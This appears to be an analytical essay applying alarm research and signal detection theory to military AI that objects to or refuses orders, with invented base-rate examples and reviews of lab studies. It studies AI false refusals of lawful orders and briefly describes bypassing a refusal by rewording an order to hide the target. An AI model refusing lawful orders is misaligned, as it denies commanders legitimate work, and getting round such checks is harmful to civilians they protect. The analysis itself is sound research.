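# Nuisance alarms, the cry-wolf effect and the disabling of safety automation: what they predict for military AI that refuses orders

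## Warnings, interlocks and AI refusals: the background

A nuisance alarm is a warning that sounds as its designers intended but calls for no action. People who have heard many alarms when there was no danger tend to answer the next one more slowly, or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy. Some people go further and switch the device off. The problem is an old one in kitchens and cockpits, and it may now reach military command, because armed forces have begun to work with AI systems that can object to an instruction or refuse to carry it out. If such a system often objects to or refuses lawful orders, will commanders still heed it when it is right?

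Some commands already use such models. Kane and Chaudhry report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Pentagon has also sought an OpenAI system that refuses less often, according to documents that Udinmwen describes in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (2026).

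### What an alarm can get wrong

When burnt toast sets off a smoke detector, the result is a false alarm, which is a warning of a danger that is absent. It is also a nuisance alarm, because the detector reacted to smoke as designed and the cook need only open a window. The two terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. Dust in the sensor can set the detector off when there is no smoke, which is a false alarm and a malfunction. An alarm for a pan fire that the cook is already smothering is a nuisance but not false, since the danger is real but the cook doesn't need the warning.

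The difference between false alarms and nuisance alarms also applies to AI. A system that objects to a strike because it has mistaken a barracks for a school has raised a false alarm. A system that points out a real legal question that the commander's lawyer settled an hour ago has raised a nuisance alarm. Better image recognition might prevent the false alarm, but it would not prevent the nuisance alarm, because the system's reasoning there was sound and it only lacked a record of the lawyer's answer.

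A miss is a real danger that doesn't set off the alarm, such as a fire that smoulders behind a closed bedroom door. Designers can usually get fewer misses but more false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold at which the device sounds. A smoke detector that reacts to very faint smoke will catch more fires, but it will also go off more often when someone makes toast.

Trusting a detector when it sounds and trusting it when it is quiet are separate habits. The researcher Joachim Meyer called them compliance and reliance, as Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues explain in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009). Compliance means taking the action a warning calls for when it sounds, as a family does when it leaves the house because of an alarm. Reliance means doing nothing because the system is silent and so all seems well, as when the family sleeps soundly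 because the hallway is quiet. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), treat the cry-wolf effect as a loss of compliance, in which people become less ready to act when the alarm sounds.

Reliance may well survive that loss. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for clinicians. The clinicians' errors fell on some cases and rose on others, and the researchers found signs of automation bias, or undue deference to a computer's output, which could occur even when clinicians reported mistrusting the tool. As one possible explanation, they propose that a clinician who would have recalled a patient over a doubtful feature becomes less cautious when the software leaves that feature unmarked. A commander might likewise dismiss an AI's objections yet examine an order less carefully when the AI raises none.

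### Warnings and interlocks

All a smoke detector can do is make a noise. An interlock is a device that blocks an action, or forces a safe one, until some condition holds. A factory press that will not close while its guard stands open has one. A worker who hears a buzzer can ignore it and carry on, but a worker at the press cannot carry on without doing something about the interlock:

- obey it, by closing the guard;
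- override it, which means overruling a single block by a permitted route, such as a supervisor's key for one maintenance run;
- bypass it, which means defeating it by a route that its designers or the rules did not permit, such as holding the guard switch down with a finger;
- disable it, by wiring the switch shut for good, and so lose every later block, including the one that would have saved a hand.

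An AI objection, in which the system warns against an order that it will still carry out, resembles the buzzer. An AI refusal, in which the system does not carry out an order because it judges the order impermissible, resembles the interlock. A false objection takes a few seconds of the commander's attention, but a false refusal, meaning the refusal of a legitimate order, can cause the mission to fail. People irritated by a warning may mostly ignore it, but it still sounds and someone may notice it. They can't get past an interlock by ignoring it, so they have to bypass or remove it, and removing it has a lasting effect.

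The line between warnings and interlocks is less sharp in practice than described above. Alberdi and colleagues note that pilots have strict instructions to treat every message from their collision-avoidance system as genuine and urgent. The system cannot force pilots to comply, but the rule nearly does. A military organisation could also require a commander to respond to an AI objection, for instance by answering it in writing or calling a lawyer. That would make objections harder to ignore, but false ones would take more time and effort to deal with.

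The smoke detector comparison also understates the incentive to ignore an AI system's warnings. A family that ignores its smoke detector puts itself in danger. When an AI system objects that a strike will kill civilians, the commander suffers most of the consequences of heeding a false objection, but people elsewhere suffer most of the consequences of ignoring a true one. Fear of prosecution reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it. However, a smoke detector only sounds an alarm, whereas a language model can give its reasons, which the commander can check.

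### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The most common terms for how people go wrong with automation come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever the machine does not do.

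The cry-wolf effect is a form of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause disuse. They blame designers, who often leave out the base rate (how often the danger occurs among all the cases the system judges) when they set the trade-off between false alarms and misses. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on air traffic control, also links false alarms to disuse. It describes a control room where false alerts of aircraft conflicts are frequent and sound the same as other alarms, and suggests that controllers there might come to disregard system alerts, which it equates with disuse. If that is right, an unreliable alarm can lead people to ignore reliable ones that sound like it. An AI system that words every objection in the same even tone, whether it concerns a missing form or a hospital, would risk the same effect.

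Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues noted in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, that misuse and disuse are both frequent. With an AI system that screens orders, misuse would mean relying on the absence of an objection instead of legal review. Disuse would range from dismissing objections unread to switching the screening off. Abuse would be a ministry installing a model that can refuse orders at an air-defence post without asking what the crew should do in the seconds after a refusal. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which makes the people who chose an alarm partly responsible when operators disconnect it.

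"Disuse" sounds like a criticism of the operator, but it should not always be read as one. Alberdi and colleagues report that the researcher Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency" because it implies that operators are at fault when the trouble often lies in the tool. The same goes for a commander who stops listening to a system that is nearly always wrong. The scheme also does not predict who will stop listening. Trust, workload and risk all influence whether people use automation, but Parasuraman and Riley found that these factors interact, and that individuals differ so much that prediction is difficult.

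### Refusal in weapons and decision-support systems

*Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, a 2026 essay by Arthur Holland Michel for the Center for War Studies in Denmark, gives the fullest account of what it means for a military machine to refuse. He defines "agentic refusal" as a computerised system rejecting an instruction, or deviating from it, "so as to maintain alignment with a higher goal". Chatbots already do this when they refuse to count to a million or to give a recipe for mustard gas. A weapon would do it by not attacking a target close to many civilians. The definition is broad enough to include refusals that involve no judgement about what is permissible, such as the refusal to count to a million. Holland Michel also observes that people who call for failsafes and self-destruct features have endorsed a kind of refusal, perhaps without noticing.

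When a weapon's AI refuses an order, the missile stays on its rail or the drone turns away. A decision-support system advises people and does not fire, so its refusal means that it will not produce the target list or the draft order. A staff officer can then reword the request, try another model or do the work by hand. This kind of refusal is an interlock that staff can bypass in several ways, whereas the crew of a weapon that will not fire may have no other weapon available.

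Many people regard refusal as a safeguard. Amnesty International argues against autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that they cannot refuse an illegal order. Holland Michel doubts that the safeguard works as its supporters suppose. He takes complying with a law to mean intending to follow it and acting on that intention. When a machine blocks an unlawful act, the human's intention no longer determines what happens. The human has neither broken the law nor followed it; the result is "some third thing". The more closely designers tie refusals to legal rules, the less room the user has to comply or fail to comply. Many people hold that the lawful use of autonomous weapons requires human agency, and a weapon that refuses may be harder to reconcile with that standard. He grants that the practical consequences might be indistinguishable from those of deliberate compliance.

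The argument is persuasive when a commander knowingly orders an atrocity, because the commander deserves no credit for the survivors if the drone refuses. It is weaker when a commander wrongly believes that a building is empty. That commander means to obey the law, and a drone that refuses because civilians are inside helps carry out that intention. A commander can also exercise agency before giving the order. A driver who fits a speed limiter has chosen to keep to the limit, and a commander who picks a weapon because it refuses certain targets has made a similar choice.

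Shany and Shereshevsky, in *Programmed to Obey* (2025), are also concerned with human agency, but they focus on the freedom to refrain from lawful killing, which they consider fundamental to human dignity. The law of war permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it. A weapon that refuses orders takes away the power to strike but leaves the freedom to refrain intact. It also does nothing about their main worry, which is a machine that applies force to the full extent the law allows.

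Designers could meet much of Holland Michel's objection by having the system object and then obey, or by giving the commander an override. The human would then have a choice again, and compliance would be real. But civilians would be safe only if the commander took the objection seriously, which a long run of false objections might prevent. A false refusal without an override is worse on Holland Michel's own terms, because it takes away the agency of someone who meant to act lawfully and prevents no violation.

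### The presumption that orders are lawful

US military law already has a rule about when people must refuse orders. Doctrine clearly requires officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, as Shulkitas notes in *The Discipline of Refusal* (2026). The Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which The Orders Project reprints in *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), gives the example of an order to fire on the shipwrecked. Under the same manual, subordinates need not screen orders for questionable points of legality and may presume that an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary.

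Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, courts too may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and "it is disobeyed at the peril of the subordinate". A Navy and Marine Corps appeals court repeated those words in *United States v. Hayes* (2025). The only exception is a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. The Orders Project's collection includes a case on each kind of order. In 1973 the Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction of Lieutenant William Calley for the My Lai killings, because anyone should have recognised an order to kill unresisting villagers as illegal. In 2001 its successor upheld the conviction of Michael New, a soldier who refused to wear United Nations insignia, because his own reading of the law was no defence.

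In *Reforming Military Obedience*, Nohle objects that the rule still binds soldiers to carry out orders that breach other limits on the use of force, such as the ban on aggression, and proposes a legal right to refuse those too. Whether or not the rule should change, it affects how commanders would receive an AI system's refusals. A model that searched every order for legal doubts would be doing what the Law of War Manual excuses soldiers from doing, and it would face none of the penalties that deter soldiers from refusing. A commander who presumes that orders are lawful will also tend to count a refusal as false unless someone proves otherwise, and there may be no time for that during an operation. Commanders could therefore believe they have seen more false refusals than occurred.

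Correct refusals would be few if the system held to the soldier's standard. Maurer argues in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* (2026) that orders unlawful on their face are rare, and that most troubling orders are neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful. When orders that warrant refusal are that rare, even an accurate system can be wrong most of the times it refuses.

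## Theory: why most warnings of rare dangers are false

The share of refusals that are wrong depends on how well the system distinguishes lawful orders from unlawful ones, how readily it refuses, and how rare unlawful orders are. Signal detection theory covers the first two factors, and Bayes' rule adds the third.

### Signal detection theory

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to measure how well electronic receivers picked out radio signals from noise. Psychologists soon applied it to human perception, and Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, point out that the theory can describe a person, a machine, or the two working together. The standard version assumes that the signal, the event the detector is meant to find, is either present or absent. The detector usually answers yes or no.

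Suppose an AI system scores every order by how unlawful it looks. Unlawful orders usually score higher than lawful ones, but scores vary enough within each group that a graph would show two overlapping bell-shaped curves. A lawful strike on a depot beside a clinic might fall in the overlap, and so might an unlawful order written in bland administrative language. No rule that uses only the score can sort the orders in the overlap without mistakes.

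The system therefore needs a threshold, a score above which it refuses. A threshold turns "evidence that is a matter of degree" into a yes or a no (Swets, 1992, *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*). The hit rate is the share of unlawful orders that score above the threshold. The false-alarm rate, here called the false-refusal rate, is the share of lawful orders that score above it. On the graph, each rate is the fraction of the area under its curve that lies to the right of the threshold.

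Sensitivity is how far apart the two curves stand. Its usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in units of standard deviation. If both curves are normal and equally wide, an analyst can work it out from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

Moving the threshold doesn't change d′. A lower threshold takes in more of both curves, so the system refuses more unlawful orders but also more lawful ones. Designers can reduce both misses and false alarms only by improving the detector, for example by giving it better intelligence about the target.

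Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, note that the designer typically chooses the alarm threshold, and that the best setting depends on how probable the signal is and how harmful or beneficial each outcome would be. Designers of air traffic alerts choose thresholds that minimise misses because a collision is so harmful, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998).

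### Predictive value and the base rate

A system that refuses 90% of unlawful orders has a hit rate of 90%. Its predictive value, the share of its refusals that are correct, may be different. A commander needs the predictive value because, when the system refuses an order, the commander doesn't yet know whether the order was unlawful.

Call the base rate of unlawful orders b, the hit rate h and the false-refusal rate f. Out of all orders, a fraction b are unlawful and the system refuses h of those, which makes b × h correct refusals. The remaining 1 − b are lawful and the system refuses f of those, which makes (1 − b) × f false refusals. Dividing the correct refusals by all refusals gives Bayes' rule for this case:

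predictive value = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The same rule is easier to read as odds:

odds that a refusal is correct = [b / (1 − b)] × [h / f]

The first bracket is the odds, before the system responds, that an order is unlawful. The second is how many times more likely the system is to refuse an unlawful order than a lawful one. If unlawful orders are very rare, the first bracket is very small, and the second has to be very large to make up for it.

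Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this reasoning to devices that warn drivers of impending crashes. Engineers had built sensitive detectors with low false-alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that few of the alarms would be true. The National Research Council used figures from their analysis to make the same point about air traffic control. If one case in 1,000 is hazardous, even a system that misses only one hazard in 1,000 and gives a false alarm in just 5.9% of safe cases will produce only about one true alarm in every 60.

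A detector can do well in a laboratory and badly outside it because the base rates differ. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler gave one group of participants a cue whose threat warnings were right 95% of the time. Half of the images contained a threat. If only one in 1,000 had, warnings from a cue with the same error rates would have been right less than 2% of the time.

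People find this hard to work out. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, describe an airport scanner that correctly classifies 95% of dangerous bags and 95% of safe ones. If 1% of bags are dangerous, only 16% of its alarms are correct. They give several reasons why people misjudge such cases: the base rate may not be available, people neglect it even when it is, and they confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm.

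### An invented example: 10,000 orders

The figures in this example are invented. A headquarters issues 10,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful. Its AI system refuses 9 of those 10. It also refuses 2% of the 9,990 lawful orders, or about 200. Nine of the roughly 209 refusals are correct, so the predictive value is about 4%.

If the false-refusal rate were 0.1%, the system would refuse about 10 lawful orders, and about 47% of its refusals would be correct. For 90% of its refusals to be correct, it could refuse only about one in 10,000 lawful orders.

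These improvements assume that the system still catches nine unlawful orders out of ten. A stricter threshold would not achieve that by itself. The original system has a d′ of about 3.3. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, moving its threshold gives these results:

| False-refusal rate | Unlawful orders it refuses (of 10) | Lawful orders it refuses (of 9,990) | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
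| 16% | 9.9 | about 1,600 | 0.6% |
| 2% | 9 | about 200 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 6 | about 10 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 3.5 | about 1 | 78% |

In the last row nearly four refusals in five are correct, but the system lets most unlawful orders through. To keep catching nine in ten unlawful orders, it would need a d′ of about 4.4 at the 0.1% rate and about 5.0 at the 0.01% rate. Wickens and Colcombe describe the same trade-off in aviation, where designers who want few misses at a low base rate must accept more false alarms. They also cite Sorkin and Woods (1985), who showed that a person with an automated detector may outperform a person alone only when the detector's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

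The system's silence is much more reliable than its refusals, only 4% of which are correct. At the 2% setting it lets about 9,791 orders pass, and only one of them is unlawful. A commander could reasonably rely on the silence while doubting the refusals. Wiczorek and colleagues draw on Joachim Meyer's analysis, in which compliance with alerts should depend only on how often alerts are right, and reliance on silence only on how often silence is right.

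### When it pays to yield

The commander should consider how much harm each kind of mistake would do, as well as the predictive value of 4%. The airport alarm is wrong five times out of six, but the officer should still search the bag, because an unnecessary search does little harm and a bomb could kill hundreds of people.

Let C be the cost of needlessly halting a lawful order, H the harm of carrying out an unlawful one, and p the predictive value. A commander who yields to a refusal has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, since the halt may have been needless. A commander who goes ahead has an expected loss of p × H. Yielding is better when the second loss is larger, which means when

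p / (1 − p) > C / H

The commander should yield when the odds that the refusal is correct exceed the harm of a needless halt divided by the harm of a wrongful act. In the invented example those odds are 9 to 200, or about 1 to 22. Yielding is therefore the better choice only if a wrongful act would do more than about 22 times as much harm as a needless halt.

Some orders easily meet that condition. If a halt would delay a strike on a warehouse by an hour, and the AI has objected that families are sheltering inside, the commander should wait, even though the objection is probably false. But if a halt would leave a platoon under fire without support, and the AI is concerned about damage to an empty building, the commander should go ahead. Ignoring a warning can therefore be rational, although people in experiments don't always follow the rule. If the false-refusal rate were 0.1% and the hit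 rate stayed the same, the harm the AI warns of would only have to be about 1.1 times as bad as a halt, and a reasonable commander could ignore far fewer refusals.

If commanders have good reason to ignore most refusals, they and the designer have probably made different assumptions. A designer who used the same rule as the commanders, with the same values of C and H and the same base rate, would set the threshold at the score where the odds that an order is unlawful equal C / H. Every refused order would then have odds at least that high, and yielding would always be the better choice. In the example, the odds at the threshold are only about 1 to 275, so the 2% setting is right for a designer who counts a wrongful act as 275 times as bad as a needless halt. A commander who counts it as only 10 times as bad will ignore the refusals even though the system works as its designer intended.

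Designers can also cause this mismatch by accident if they overlook the base rate, as Parasuraman and Riley describe. Or the commander may know something the system doesn't, such as that a lawyer has cleared the order. A cleared order is less likely than the average order to be unlawful, so a refusal is more likely to be false.

### Bypassing, overriding and disabling

The rule above fits an objection, which a commander can ignore at no extra cost. Getting past a refusal has a cost of its own, K, which includes the effort and the expected penalty (the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it). Going ahead now pays only when

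(1 − p) × C > p × H + K

Suppose that in the example a wrongful act is ten times as bad as a needless halt. A commander would then ignore an objection, because ten is less than 22. If the AI refuses instead, the commander gains by going ahead only if K is less than about half as bad as a needless halt. A permitted override may require only a typed explanation. A bypass, such as rewording the order to hide what the target is, takes more effort and could lead to a court martial.

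Heavier penalties would make commanders yield more often, but they wouldn't make the refusals more accurate. The system would still halt about 200 lawful orders, and the force would still suffer the consequences. And when soldiers will die unless an order goes through, C may be so large that no realistic penalty outweighs it.

Overriding and disabling differ in how much protection they give up. A commander who overrides one refusal takes a 4% risk of carrying out an unlawful order. A commander who disables the system before the 10,000 orders begin avoids about 200 needless halts but also loses all nine correct refusals. For a commander who would otherwise have accepted every refusal, and leaving aside any penalty, disabling the system is worthwhile if 200 × C is greater than 9 × H. This means H must be less than about 22 times C, the same threshold as before. A commander who would have overridden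 every refusal unread has a clear incentive to disable the system, because doing so saves the effort of 209 overrides and loses no further protection.

Disabling the system takes away the chance to treat refusals differently. Suppose that a legal adviser can establish whether a refusal is correct. Checking all 209 refusals would stop nine unlawful orders, so the checks are worth making if one unlawful order does more than about 23 times as much harm as one check. A check may do far less harm than a needless halt. If it does a fiftieth as much, the checks are worth making even when an unlawful order does only half as much harm as a needless halt. With the system off, there are no refusals to check. The commander also stops learning how accurate the system is, and may never find out that an update has cut the false refusals from 200 to 10. An air-defence crew with a few seconds to fire has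 no time to consult an adviser, so for them overriding has less of an advantage over disabling.

### How far the assumptions hold

The rule assumes that the commander knows the error rates. The National Research Council advises caution with estimates of probabilities close to 0 or 1, because the uncertainty tends to be very large relative to the estimate. If testers gave the system 10,000 lawful orders and saw no false refusals, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, which would make the predictive value in the example 75%. A commander who judges from experience has far fewer cases to learn from. When 4% of refusals are correct, there is about an 11% chance that the first 50 will all be false, and a commander who had seen only those could easily conclude that the system is never right to refuse.

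The predictive value is also an average over all refusals, so it applies to a particular refusal only if the commander cannot tell one kind from another. But errors often have a common cause. Suppose that 150 of the 200 false refusals came from one outdated map that shows a closed hospital as open. Once the staff know this, they can override those refusals safely. Of the remaining 59 refusals, 9 are correct, or about 15%, and yielding is the better choice if the harm it would prevent is more than about six times the harm caused by a halt. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, found that drivers also respond differently to different kinds of alarm. Alarms they could not explain lowered their trust, while unnecessary but understandable ones raised it.

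Independence matters even more when commanders ask for a second opinion. If a second system has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, about 67% of the orders that both refuse are unlawful. If it uses the same map and makes all the same mistakes, the figure stays at 4%. Human reviewers may not be independent either. The National Research Council gives the example of a trainee controller who notices a senior colleague's error but is reluctant to question it.

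Base rates can change too. If a campaign turned brutal and 100 orders in 10,000 were unlawful, the predictive value of the same system would rise to about 31%, and yielding to a refusal would be worthwhile if carrying out an unlawful order were at least about twice as harmful as blocking a lawful one. Commanders who had learned to ignore refusals in better times would then be ignoring them when they were most often right. Conversely, if commanders stop giving plainly unlawful orders because they expect the AI to refuse, a larger share of the remaining refusals will be false, even though the system has deterred unlawful orders. An enemy can also lower the predictive value by provoking false refusals, for instance by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks.

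These calculations all treat each order as either lawful or unlawful, but Maurer thinks most troubling orders are not clearly either. Parasuraman and colleagues describe the same difficulty in air traffic control in their work on fuzzy signals. US regulations define a conflict between two aircraft by fixed distances, which the researchers simplify to five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Yet a controller may see two planes eight miles apart as an urgent problem in busy airspace, and two planes six miles apart as no problem in level cruise. The researchers propose rating each event's degree of "signal" from 0 to 1. A refusal of a doubtful order would then count as partly correct and partly false. If 50 of the 200 false refusals in the example concerned orders rated half unlawful, the predictive value would be about 16% rather than 4%.

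Lastly, the rule assumes a commander who wants to obey the law and gives full weight to the harm. Suppose a wrongful strike is 100 times as bad as a needless halt, but the commander gives the victims only a fifth of the weight they deserve. The ratio in the commander's calculation is then 20, which is below 22, so the commander goes ahead when yielding would have been right. A commander who intends the unlawful act doesn't want to avoid H at all, so a more accurate system gives that commander no extra reason to yield. An objection would not stop such a person, but a refusal might if getting past it were difficult enough or the penalty severe enough.

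## Laboratory experiments on unreliable alarms

A commander who followed the rule in the last section would either yield to all indistinguishable refusals or overrule them all. Psychologists have tested whether people respond to alarms this way, usually by giving students a simulated job and a warning device that is often wrong. Many of the students answered some alarms and ignored others, and their choices depended heavily on whether they could check an alarm before responding.

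### Cancelled shocks

In the experiments behind *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told participants that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them with it again. They were less afraid the second time. Breznitz called this loss of fear the false alarm effect.

Some versions also let participants protect themselves. The threat built up through three warnings, A, B and C, and participants had three minutes to act. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as Warning A began. Breznitz thought the timing of this decision might explain how fear and protective action were related, so he used instructions to change the timing in the next experiment.

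These participants expected to suffer the shock themselves. A commander who reads an AI system's objection to a strike is usually not the person in danger, and so may have little fear to lose. The commander's response is more likely to depend on how often the objections have been right. Later experimenters directly varied how often alarms were right.

### Probability matching

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students at the University of Central Florida tasks from a computerised performance test and interrupted them with alarms. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and their urgency was low, medium or high. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all of them or none. Urgency and the difficulty of the main task had modest effects on how often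 students responded. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) published the study as *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*.

Matching leads to more mistakes than necessary. Suppose that 25% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes the true ones. Someone who ignores them all makes the right choice 75% of the time. Someone who matches, by answering a random quarter of them, is right 62.5% of the time, because most of the alarms they answer are false and they catch only a quarter of the true ones. Matching is not sensible even when a missed danger is much worse than a needless response, because if that difference makes one alarm worth answering, it makes every identical alarm worth answering.

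In the invented headquarters, 9 of about 209 refusals were correct. A commander who matched the rate of yielding to the share of correct refusals would yield to about nine. If those nine were a random selection, the chance that none concerned an unlawful order would be about two in three, so the commander would halt several lawful operations and probably prevent no crime.

People also match probabilities in tasks that don't involve alarms. In the experiments in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, they did so even when they had money at stake and the outcomes had no pattern to exploit. Many of them rated the all-or-none strategy as better once the researchers described it. Those who matched scored lower on the cognitive reflection test, which measures how well people resist an intuitive but wrong answer. Training might therefore reduce matching, but that would not necessarily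 make people safer. A commander who learns that matching is a mistake, and who believes that 96% of refusals are false, might stop yielding to any of them.

Unreliable warnings also slow people down. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how quickly people responded as the share of true warnings varied. According to the summary in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), most responses were immediate when at least 39% of warnings were true, but people clearly shifted to slow responses when only 25% were. A slow response can still be careful, since the person may be looking for other evidence.

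### What individuals do

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants in total, and the first shows that group averages can be misleading. In it, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while about six containers of finished product passed a control station each minute. When a red light indicated a faulty container, the student had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass, with nothing on the screen to show whether the light was right.

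The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers kept these rates fixed and changed only the share of containers that were faulty, from about 5% in one group to about 80% in another, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. Each student practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer for every wrong decision, and then saw the alarm's actual error figures. Students earned two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, and the points counted towards a cash bonus.

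By the second half of the session, students answered about 16% of the alarms when 10% were true, and nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were. Individual students used different strategies, although the averages at the lower reliabilities looked like almost perfect probability matching. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically all. Even those who answered only some alarms tended to answer more often than matching would predict, such as about 66% of the time when half the alarms were true.

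Students who ignored nearly every alarm were acting sensibly under the scoring rules if fewer than half of their alarms were true. They also had more time for the arithmetic, and the groups with less reliable alarms completed more orders. Manzey and colleagues point out that ignoring alarms is rational only if misses are not far worse than false alarms, and that it may not be the safe choice.

Whether participants could check the alarms may partly explain the difference between this result and the 90% who matched in the earlier study. Manzey and colleagues cite Bliss's review of his own experiments, in which at most 12% of participants gave all-or-none responses when they could check an alarm's validity, but up to 52% did when they could not. However, the alarms in those experiments were true at least half the time, so the review provides little evidence about the much less reliable alarms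 that are common in practice.

Trust was a poor predictor of how often the students responded to alarms. *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* reports trust ratings from what appear to be the same 56 people. Trust in the alarms was lowest when half were true, and higher when only 10% were. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the students were rating how predictable the alarms were, and an alarm that is nearly always false is quite predictable. How often students responded correlated more strongly with their estimates of the alarm's reliability (0.65) than with their trust in it (0.35). Trust did not explain the link between estimated reliability and response rate.

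A survey asking officers whether they trust an AI system might therefore miss the problem. An officer could report moderate trust because the system is consistent, and still ignore its objections. The students also slightly overestimated the reliability of alarms that were 10% reliable, and slightly underestimated alarms that were 70% or 90% reliable. If commanders made the same mistake, they would underrate a system that was usually right. The students had a buzzer to correct them during practice, and commanders might not have similar feedback.

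### Do false alarms make people distrust silence?

According to Meyer, false alarms should lower only compliance. If an alarm often sounds falsely but misses nothing, its user should respond slowly when it sounds but get on with other work when it is quiet. Misses should lower only reliance, so the user of an alarm that often misses dangers will keep checking the raw information and have less attention for other work.

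Dixon and Wickens tested this in 2006 with pilots who guided a simulated drone through waypoints, searched for targets, and watched four gauges for system failures. An automated aid sounded an alert when it classified a gauge reading as a failure. More misses affected only reliance, as Meyer's account predicts. More false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance, but the measures of the pilots' other work were too insensitive to confirm this. Dixon and colleagues describe a follow-up that tracked pilots' eyes. With frequent false alarms, the pilots looked more at the gauges and less at their other tasks.

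Dixon and colleagues then designed an experiment with a more sensitive measure and an aid that made many more errors. They asked 32 undergraduates to keep a moving target under control with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 main trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught all 40 of these failures but gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

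The false alarms lowered compliance, as expected. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond when a failure triggered a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid and 0.91 seconds with no aid. They eventually agreed with 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones, so they were probably checking the gauge before they answered. Misses did not lower compliance. Students whose aid missed most failures responded to its rare alarms in 0.37 seconds.

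The disputed result is the tracking error in the seconds before any alarm or failure. If false alarms leave reliance intact, students should have been able to concentrate on the joystick during those seconds. The error averaged 243 in the false-alarm group, 182 in the group whose aid missed failures, and about 100 to 130 among students with a perfect aid or none. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance, whereas misses damage only reliance.

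They offer three possible reasons. Alarms may interrupt other work just by attracting attention. False alarms may be so noticeable that people come to think the aid is generally unreliable, without distinguishing its false alarms from its misses. Or students may have looked at the gauge early to judge the next alarm faster, although their slow responses count against that. The third explanation deserves some weight because the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. Silence at the start of a trial nearly always meant that an alarm was coming, so a student who glanced at the gauge may have been preparing for it rather than doubting the silence.

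Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance on green lights. In their first experiment, students let nearly all containers with a green light pass as long as at least 86% of green lights were correct, whether 10% or 50% of red lights were correct. In a later version, students could also inspect a container, which let them show doubt about a green light without acting against it. The group with the most false alarms relied most on green lights, but its green lights were also the most accurate, which could have hidden an effect of the false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to detect such an effect.

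The design of the aid may also matter. Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to do a flight-like tracking task while a cockpit display warned of possible collisions. The display was right about three times in four throughout. In one experiment it made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and in another it made four times as many false alarms as misses. With more false alarms, the pilots complied with the warnings less, but their tracking improved. Unlike with the aids that Dixon and colleagues compared, the lower alert threshold that produced more false alarms also reduced missed conflicts, so the pilots could leave the display alone when it was quiet. In Colcombe's dissertation on four cockpit-alert experiments, however, higher false-alarm rates led to poorer performance on the other tasks.

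There is stronger evidence that false alarms reduce compliance than that they reduce reliance. If Meyer is right, a commander who has seen many false objections will dismiss the next one but still treat an order without an objection as safe. If Dixon and colleagues are right, the commander may also start reading unchallenged orders more closely. That would protect civilians from the system's misses, but it would take up the attention the system was supposed to save, and a staff that had to review every order would have less reason to keep the system on.

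### Checking an alarm before answering it

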